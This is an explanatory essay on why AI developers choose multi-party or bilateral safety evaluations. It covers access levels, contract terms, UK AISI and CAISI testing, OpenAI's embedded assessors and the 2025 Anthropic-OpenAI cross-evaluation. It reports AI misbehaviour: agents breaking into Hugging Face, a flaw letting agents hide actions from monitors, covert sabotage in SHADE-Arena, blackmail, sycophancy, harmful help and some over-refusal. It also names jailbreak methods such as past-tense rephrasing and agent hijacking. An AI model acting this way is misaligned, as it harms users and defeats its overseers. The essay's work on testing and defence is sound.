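# Why AI developers join multi-party evaluation exercises rather than bilateral testing arrangements

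## Who tests whom in bilateral and multi-party evaluation

The developers of the most capable AI models test them before release, and they also let outsiders test them. In bilateral testing, the more common arrangement, one developer makes a private agreement with one evaluator, which may be a government institute, a non-profit or a contractor, and the terms bind only those two. In a multi-party exercise, several developers, several evaluators or both take part in an evaluation under a shared plan. A developer that joins one accepts terms it did not write alone. Some leading developers have still joined, though bilateral testing remains common even among them. There are several competing explanations for this pattern, and not all of them are compatible.

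### What an evaluation is, and why outsiders run some of them

Researchers typically evaluate an AI system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations measure what a system can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned, and some examine the developer's safety procedures rather than the model. Red teaming is an adversarial evaluation in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm.

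Evaluation is distinct from verification and auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for checking whether one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and "audit" for a systematic examination of a whole organisation's records, technology and claims. According to the paper, frontier AI auditing in the full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, and most outside work measured what models can do.

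Developers use the results when deciding whether and how to release a model. They may train the model to refuse certain requests, restrict who can use it, or postpone the launch and test again. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure the results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

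Developers have their own staff for all this, but they also have reasons to bring in outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outsiders can confirm the company's safety claims, catch blind spots, and make others more willing to trust its results. Brundage and colleagues add that a company rushing to launch has a conflict of interest when it judges whether it is being careful enough, and that members of a close-knit team can talk each other out of their doubts. They also list commercial benefits, such as easier sales to wary customers and government agencies, and evidence to show a court that the developer took care. Before certain releases, two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But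 a single evaluator under a bilateral agreement can provide all these benefits, so none of them is a reason to prefer a shared exercise.

### First, second and third parties

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, describe a spectrum of independence that runs from first-party evaluation by the developer, through second-party evaluation by contractors, to third-party evaluation by independent people. Many writers use "third party" more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) counts anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system as a third party, which on its face could include another employee of the same company.

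OpenAI's use of "third party" falls in between. It calls its outside testers third-party assessors, but they sign non-disclosure agreements and OpenAI offers all of them compensation, in money or free use of its models. Some decline it, and OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. Under the stricter classification, most of these assessors would be second parties.

The distinction matters because more independent evaluators tend to have less access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) credits third-party evaluation with scale (thousands of willing testers), diversity, and freedom from commercial and contractual ties to the developer. Evaluators without such ties usually see only what any customer sees. A contract can give them more access, but it makes them somewhat less independent.

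### What the outsider needs

An evaluator first needs access to the model, and there are several levels of access. Black-box access only lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next fragment of text. White-box access lets the evaluator see all the internal calculations and retrain the model as they choose. Brundage and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for materials such as training data, source code and internal documents.

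Researchers disagree about where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes seeing a model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering) as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. A developer that advertises "grey-box access" may so be offering more or less than it seems to. In practice, most evaluators get black-box access through the same interface that customers' software uses.

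Developers have reasons to stop there. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities alone, and white-box access could in principle expose some of its parameters, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards can contain most of this risk, such as keeping the model on the developer's servers while the evaluator works on it remotely.

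If a commercial model declines to explain how to culture a virus, the tester cannot easily tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones, or ask the developer to switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. For GPT-5, OpenAI let the organisations testing cybersecurity and biology use the model both with and without its safety measures. A dishonest tester, or anyone who stole a tester's password, could misuse a model without these safeguards.

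Internal documents help an evaluator interpret what it finds. They cover the training data, the settings of the released product, the company's own test results and its safety measures. At the lowest level of disclosure, the developer only attests to something. For example, OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit that measures dangerous capabilities, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues place complete evaluation reports and red-teaming transcripts at the highest level.

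All this takes time, including that of the developer's staff, who set up the access, answer questions and supervise, possibly in the same weeks as a launch. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones. Longer access also has a drawback, because the model may change so much before release that the evaluator has in effect tested a different one. Brundage and colleagues mention smaller obstacles that also reduce the time available, including tight limits on the number of queries, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and updates to the model halfway through that invalidate earlier results.

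Finally, bilateral contracts can restrict what an evaluator publishes. Such terms rarely become public, but OpenAI has released excerpts from its contracts. The evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication, but must first submit the text to OpenAI for written approval. Anything that an unreleased model produces is confidential, and so are the terms of the agreement. Read literally, these terms would prevent an evaluator unhappy with its conditions from describing them in public without permission. One excerpt is less strict, as it exempts results from the generally available version and ends the duty of confidentiality after two years for anything that is not a trade secret. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published assessments after OpenAI's review, but outsiders cannot tell what the review may have removed from their drafts.

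Without common rules, evaluators negotiate from a weaker position than developers, and NPR describes the relationship as lopsided. The newest form of access is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access to a developer's internal models, systems and staff. Much depends on the detailed terms of that access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would grant outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even with generous access, evaluators would still have to work out how to turn it into useful findings, which is the question behind Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

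### Five arrangements

The simplest arrangement, with one developer and one evaluator, is also the hardest to count because some developers do not name their testers. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessment without identifying the assessors, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether those assessors are allowed to discuss their work.

Two developers can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 (PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* gives a short account). Such an exchange has only two parties, but it differs from ordinary bilateral testing because they are competitors. Unlike a contractor with no model of its own, a rival can use what it learns to improve its own model. Because the testing is mutual, each company also holds findings that could embarrass the other. For these reasons,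 cross-developer testing belongs with the multi-party exercises.

A common evaluator assesses several developers in the same exercise, under a shared plan, and keeps each developer's confidential information from the others. METR's Frontier Risk Report took this form. If an institute tests five companies' models under five unrelated contracts, it has run five bilateral tests, however similar they look from outside, because they have no shared plan.

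The same caution applies when several evaluators test one model. OpenAI coordinated outside assessments of GPT-5's ability to work autonomously, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. OpenAI's account does not show that the evaluators worked to a common plan, so these may have been separate bilateral tests with OpenAI. A joint effort would look more like the consortium that Brundage and colleagues describe, in which two or more organisations conduct an audit together and none leads.

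A public event may have hundreds of testers or more, and the developer does not choose them individually. At the Generative Red Team 2 event at DEF CON 32, a hacker convention in Las Vegas in 2024, participants received a document stating the model's purpose and what counted as a flaw. They had to submit statistically valid reports through a dedicated platform, and an independent panel mediated disputes. Longpre and colleagues take the event as proof that structured testing by outsiders can work on a large scale.

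| Arrangement | What the developer hands over | Who sees it | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, one evaluator | Whatever the contract lists, from ordinary access to a helpful-only model and internal results | The evaluator's staff | Often the developer, through a right of approval |
| Two developers testing each other | Use of its models, with some safeguards relaxed | A competitor's researchers | Each company, for its own findings |
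| One evaluator, several developers | Model access and confidential information, separately from each developer | The common evaluator, but not the other developers | The terms that all the participants accept |
| Several evaluators, one model | The same model, with extras that vary by evaluator | Each evaluator, for its own part | The developer under separate contracts; the joint plan if there is one |
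| Public event with many testers | A model and a statement of its purpose and scope | Everyone who takes part | The event's disclosure rules |

### Consent and availability

A model can appear in a published comparison without its developer's agreement. This is easiest with an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, since anyone with suitable hardware can download, inspect and retrain it. An evaluator then has white-box access without asking, but may lack the means to use it. When OpenAI was preparing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them by further training. Few organisations outside the large developers could run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and had outsiders review the methods and results.

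Models that stay on the developer's servers are a harder case. Anyone can pay to use most of them, but the terms of service often prohibit safety research, and Bommasani and colleagues describe researchers working under an implied threat of a ban or even legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that people testing in good faith would not be banned or face legal action.

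A developer shows its willingness to join a shared exercise by providing what outsiders could not obtain themselves, such as a pre-release version, a model with its safeguards off, documents or staff time. Charnock and colleagues point out that without these, the product's guardrails can hide what the model can do, and limits on use may keep the sample too small for firm conclusions. A league table may include the public models of developers that declined to take part, so a table covering ten developers is not evidence that all ten participated.

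### The competing explanations

The explanations for why developers join shared exercises, or keep to bilateral ones, are these:

- Bilateral testing serves developers better, because they keep control over what outsiders see and publish.
- Developers join shared exercises to learn what their own tests miss.
- They join when they trust a common evaluator to assess them all without passing one company's secrets to another.
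- They stay away for fear that shared tests will leak, or will lose their force once the questions find their way into a model's training data.
- Competition law deters rivals from working together on tests, or, on the opposing view, leaves them ample room to do so.
- They join to answer political pressure, or to have a hand in the rules that governments will later write.

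## The view that bilateral testing serves developers better because they keep control

A developer that tests bilaterally picks its own evaluator. It also decides which model the evaluator can access, for how long, and which risks to test for, and it can decline to renew the contract if the work goes badly. When the evaluator needs something unusual, the two teams can agree on it in a meeting. In a shared exercise, the other participants have a say in all of this, and a developer that already gets outside scrutiny from a single evaluator may see little reason to share that control.

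Much of the case for bilateral testing rests on secrecy. A competitor with access to an unreleased model would learn what its maker can do and roughly when the product will arrive, and would learn more from the accompanying documents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, mentions companies' worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. A company worried about a non-profit's staff is unlikely to worry less about a competitor's.

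### Contract terms, with and without a rival

OpenAI manages the risk with a broad confidentiality clause, according to excerpts it has published from its contracts with evaluators. The clause covers anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's finances, customers, suppliers, programming techniques and research, and the evaluator may use that information only for the work OpenAI ordered. A non-profit can keep that promise fairly easily, but if a competitor's researchers did the testing, it would be hard to prove where a later idea for their own model came from. One excerpt exempts anything the recipient develops independently, provided the people who develop it had no access to the confidential information. A competitor could rely on that exemption only if it kept its testers apart from the people who train its models.

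The number of promises also grows quickly as more developers join. If five developers tested one another's models, each would receive secrets from four others, so the contract would have to cover twenty separate flows of information.

Trade secrets are harder still, because the two-year limit on confidentiality does not cover them and a rival would be accepting an open-ended restriction on its own research. The two companies would also have to agree on which facts the restriction covers, and a developer can't easily list its secrets for a competitor without giving some of them away. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that the two companies avoided most of this problem when they tested each other's models in 2025 by using only public ones. But Anthropic soon afterwards cut off a different OpenAI team's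 access to its Claude models, claiming that OpenAI had broken a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. They may well have been, but a company that signs up to test a rival's model is usually already bound by a similar rule.

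Data retention matters to both developers and evaluators. OpenAI offers some evaluators "zero-data retention", meaning it keeps no copy of their questions or the model's answers. This protects the evaluator, whose tests lose value if the developer can study them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats secrecy as a problem that model owners and evaluators share, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to solve it. If the evaluator is a rival, the developer would also want it to delete the transcripts, because a large store of a model's answers is useful for training another model. But an evaluator that has deleted its transcripts can't defend its findings when someone disputes them, and rivals are likely to dispute each other's findings.

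None of the published excerpts deals with liability, although it is a practical problem. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations that outside evaluators, including UK AISI, were running with reduced safeguards. If a model damages somebody's computers during such a test, the developer can blame the test environment and the evaluator can blame the model. In a bilateral arrangement, the two parties can agree in advance who pays. If the tester were a rival, the developer would be giving a competitor a version of its model with reduced safeguards and accepting part of the responsibility for what followed. If several developers' models were in the same environment, it might be hard even to establish which one did the damage.

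If two rivals each had the right to approve the other's drafts before publication, as OpenAI does with its evaluators' drafts, either could hold up the other's findings, and any cut would look like an attempt to hide something. Anthropic and OpenAI each published their own findings in parallel. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating developer, the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report itself.

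The developers in METR's exercise shared their most capable internal models and still decided which of their secrets became public, so they kept a good deal of control without insisting on a purely bilateral arrangement. The difficulties above are strong objections to letting a competitor do the testing, and competition law may add to them, but they are much weaker objections to using a common evaluator that keeps the competitors apart.

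### What the government institutes received and found

OpenAI's work under voluntary agreements with CAISI and UK AISI shows how much a developer may hand over when no competitor is involved. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the main account of the results, so most of what follows comes from the company being tested.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. In July 2025 its team found two security flaws that, under certain conditions, would have let an attacker remotely control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an agent by feeding it malicious instructions, and the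 full attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

The work with UK AISI was longer and deeper. From May 2025 the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor users' conversations. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so the institute could test the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. When UK AISI found a way through, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute tested them again.

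This testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of the classifiers that detect harmful requests. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats the safeguards for any harmful request) took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

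This arrangement would probably be hard to reproduce in a shared exercise with rivals. The material OpenAI gave UK AISI amounts to instructions for attacking OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to what the institute found from week to week. With several developers involved, each change might have needed everyone's consent. The episode is good evidence that bilateral testing can find and fix flaws, but weaker evidence about whether an outsider could have stopped a release, since OpenAI was free to ignore the advice.

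### Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

An embedded assessor needs more from a developer than a model to test. OpenAI tried a small version of embedded assessment from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some of the technical staff. They were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises. According to CNA, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact the broad summary released to the public. The evaluators could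 not independently disclose what it redacted.

That same summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, and the attack led to public demands for embedded assessment. Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Faculty's staff will test safeguards and assess whether Anthropic's models behave in line with human values. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this work itself because it considers it urgent, though it thinks pooled or government money should eventually fund it. Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other non-profits that planned to try parts of the arrangement at their own expense.

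OpenAI announced its four agreements, each with its own task, on 16 November in a post called "Our first phase of embedded assessments". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the post at length.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is sending six people for four months. They will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, which OpenAI calls subversion. The assessment covers four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and training checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), relevant data, monitoring records, computing power and conversations with researchers.

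These promises have limits. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that both sides must keep a record of formal conversations and that Apollo works on OpenAI's equipment.

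Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. These terms are noticeably better for the evaluator than those of the summer pilot.

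METR's main task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. METR will be able to query checkpoints from the run and read records of the model's behaviour and the monitors' alerts. It sets its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed access. The two organisations also agreed in outline on another test of the monitoring system.

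Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will use its software to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Transluce, a research organisation, will review OpenAI's own tests of how well its models are aligned after training, looking for gaps and possible improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. All four assessors can generally publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information.

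The four are working in the same company at the same time, but each has its own assignment and OpenAI's announcement describes no common plan, so in practice these are four bilateral arrangements.

They also fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. The November post offers access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Employees can usually talk to any colleague and read internal messages, but none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who spoke to NPR. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement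 of September 2026, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. That may also be true, since an evaluator can see a great deal about one training run and still be unable to look at anything else.

### Three dismissals

About six weeks before the announcement, OpenAI fired three safety employees: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak said that OpenAI had brought up their contact with outside evaluators.

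Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, said OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he believes OpenAI instead fired him because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

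OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the former employees' public letter. In the same statement, given at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that it was about to sign contracts with more of them. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

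OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. On either account, OpenAI closely polices what employees tell evaluators. The November rule that Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised staff fits this pattern, whether or not it was related to the dismissals. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If so, assessors may learn less from their interviews than the contract allows.

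### Records that outsiders hold

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has confirmed that it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 using civil investigative demands, which are formal orders to hand over documents or give testimony. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a report by the news site Axios, in which an anonymous source said the agency also plans to subpoena third-party organisations later. The newsletter AI Central names METR as one of them, but the FTC has not publicly confirmed this and CBS News names no outside organisation, so the claim is plausible but unverified.

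A developer has reason to worry either way. Investigators can go straight to an evaluator for its notes, transcripts and drafts, and a confidentiality clause will not stop them. OpenAI's contract excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court requires. The recipient must make reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure and must let the other side take part in the proceedings, but a small evaluator might not resist as hard as the developer would. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. An evaluator's notes may also contain blunt judgements that no company lawyer has read, and investigators can compare them with the developer's own account of the same incident. Bodies other than the FTC might also be interested. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

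Each additional evaluator is another place where such records might be held. A shared evaluator poses a particular problem because it holds several developers' confidential material, so a legal demand about one company's incident might expose documents about the others. Embedding assessors with the developer can reduce the risk if they work on its equipment and leave their files there, but the developer has to keep those files and can be subpoenaed for them.

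### Whether control weakens the evidence

Critics of bilateral testing say that the control that attracts developers also makes the results less convincing. They can point to a dispute over scope between OpenAI and Apollo less than three weeks after the November announcement. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result.

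Mark Chen, OpenAI's research director, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae notes that neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, which makes it difficult to judge how serious the restriction is. But Apollo's assignment includes claims about how models behave in internal use, which evidence from a single training run could not settle.

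Control over timing can have a similar effect. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, UK AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration of the model's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim that they did. The institute had worked productively with OpenAI on safeguards a year earlier, so a good relationship does not guarantee enough time before every launch.

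A developer's control over publication can mislead people even when the measurements are sound. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and in December 2024 it announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25 per cent on them. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the test. Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing this earlier. OpenAI also had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Epoch held some back to check the results independently, and said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the rest. These facts don't prove that the score was wrong, but readers would have wanted to know them when they first saw it.

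The way evaluators are paid adds to the doubt. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. This concern applies more to evaluators that depend on fees from a few developers than to METR, which took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation and had recently raised commitments of about $71 million.

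Developers reasonably reply that outsiders would see much less without these controls. OpenAI says it has non-disclosure agreements so that it can share confidential material. A company that could not protect its secrets would probably offer evaluators only the public version of the model, and they would miss the kind of flaw that UK AISI found with the safeguards partly switched off. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Anthropic also says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

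This reply is stronger when the purpose of testing is to find and fix flaws than when it is to convince the public that a model is safe. The developer's control does limited harm to finding and fixing flaws, because an evaluator with good access will still find some and the developer has its own reasons to repair them. But it seriously weakens the public evidence for safety, because readers need to know what the evaluator was not allowed to examine and whether the developer removed anything that would have changed the conclusion. Apollo's right to describe the limits of its testing helps, but readers would still lack the missing evidence.

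Developers may lose some of this control. An Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The European Union's code of practice already asks its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Neither requires a developer to join a shared exercise. Under the Illinois law, a developer still commissions its own auditor, so it could comply through a bilateral contract, but it could no longer keep the whole result private.

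## The view that developers join to learn what their own tests miss

A developer's own tests mostly find the problems its staff thought to look for. A competitor has a large collection of private tests and researchers who have spent years studying the failures of a different family of models. If those researchers looked for different problems, their tests may catch failures the developer missed. On this view, developers accept the drawbacks of a shared exercise to learn what the others have found.

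Anthropic makes this argument about tests for misaligned behaviour, in which researchers put a model in an invented situation, often over a long conversation, and see whether it does something harmful. Bowman and colleagues write that designing these situations involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", so no single team can explore all the useful ideas. They add that much of this work happens inside companies like Anthropic, which publish it late or not at all. Teams therefore have few chances to borrow from each other, and blind spots can develop.

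OpenAI's companion report gives similar reasons. The company wanted to find gaps it might otherwise miss and to understand misalignment better, but it also wanted to show that competing laboratories can work together on safety. A company could show this without learning anything, so the two companies' 2025 exercise does not cleanly test the view that developers join to learn.

### How the 2025 exercise worked

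In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's publicly released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and, for comparison, its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI tested those two Claude models and compared them with the same four models of its own. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can do this too, but users can switch it off.

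All six models are now outdated. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results appeared, and both companies have released several generations of models since. The findings are still useful as a record of what such an exercise can reveal, but not as a guide to current models.

Both teams tested the models through the API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model, so the tests did not cover the instructions and filters that products such as ChatGPT add. Each company also relaxed some safety filters outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and a customer using the finished product might have had more protection. Each company ran its own tests, so it did not have to hand over its questions, although they still passed through the other's servers.

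Anthropic had more technical trouble than OpenAI. It left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's own tools did not suit the API that o3-pro required. It also could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI could read at least some of Claude's reasoning and published extracts from it. In its main tests, Anthropic described the available software tools in the text of the conversation instead of using OpenAI's built-in method. This is probably why GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6 per cent of transcripts. Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons.

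No independent evaluator ran any of the tests, though Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research helped arrange the exercise and OpenAI had designed its scheming tests with Apollo. The companies showed each other their results before publication to reduce the risk of major misunderstandings about how to use the models, then published separate reports on 27 August.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic put most of its effort into an automated auditor. Starting from 250 written prompts, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 simulated the users and their surroundings, producing thousands of conversations. Another copy of Claude Opus 4 scored the transcripts, in most cases without information on which model was being tested. Bowman and colleagues consider the absolute scores meaningless, because the choice of prompts was fairly arbitrary, but they think clear differences between models usually reflect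 real differences in behaviour.

The clearest difference was in misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests when the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) encouraged it. They gave recipes for methamphetamine and improvised bombs, and advice on planning terrorist attacks. A simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it often helped less fully and needed a more elaborate pretext. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious, though o3 sometimes refused inappropriately, in about 4 per cent of transcripts, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

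Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them too readily. In the worst cases, the model at first suggested that a user with apparently delusional beliefs get help, but a few turns later it encouraged those beliefs. This was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

Anthropic also used a set of fictional scenarios that give a model a reason to behave badly, for example by blackmailing someone. It had to modify them for the two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, so their blackmail rates (9 per cent and 1 per cent of samples, respectively) are not comparable with those of the other models. Anthropic treats the scenarios as proof that all the models will do such things under certain prompts, not as a way to rank them.

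In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model had to complete an ordinary task and also carry out a harmful one without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's, which is the more worrying result. Anthropic thinks most of the gap came from its own set-up, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next.

A second automated auditor investigated each model 50 times without any suggested scenarios. OpenAI's models again seemed somewhat easier to misuse, but this time o3 did no better than the Claude models. The difference between the o3 results from two of Anthropic's own tools supports the argument that no single set of tests is enough, but it also suggests that a developer should be careful about changing its model because of one unfavourable result from a rival.

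Overall, Anthropic found no model egregiously misaligned and concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. The report is somewhat inconsistent about o4-mini, which it elsewhere describes as worse than Anthropic's best models on many measures. Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to praise a competitor's models, so the favourable parts of its report are fairly credible.

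### What OpenAI found

OpenAI first tested whether models put their standing instructions above a user's later requests. In one test, the system prompt contained a password and the user tried to extract it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. When users tried over several messages to talk the model out of its instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3. But OpenAI says it had expected Claude to do well, because its red-teamers had found those messages by attacking OpenAI's own models and then replayed them to the others.

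The second group of tests measured resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions rephrased in the past tense. For example, both described effective tactics for promoting racism when asked what had worked historically, while o3 and o4-mini resisted.

Claude's overall scores were slightly lower than those of o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI concluded that most of this difference came from mistakes by its automatic grader. The grader correctly scored blunt refusals but often marked more tactful ones as failures, which lowered the Claude models' scores more than those of OpenAI's models. OpenAI might not have learned this about its own test if it had run it only on its own models.

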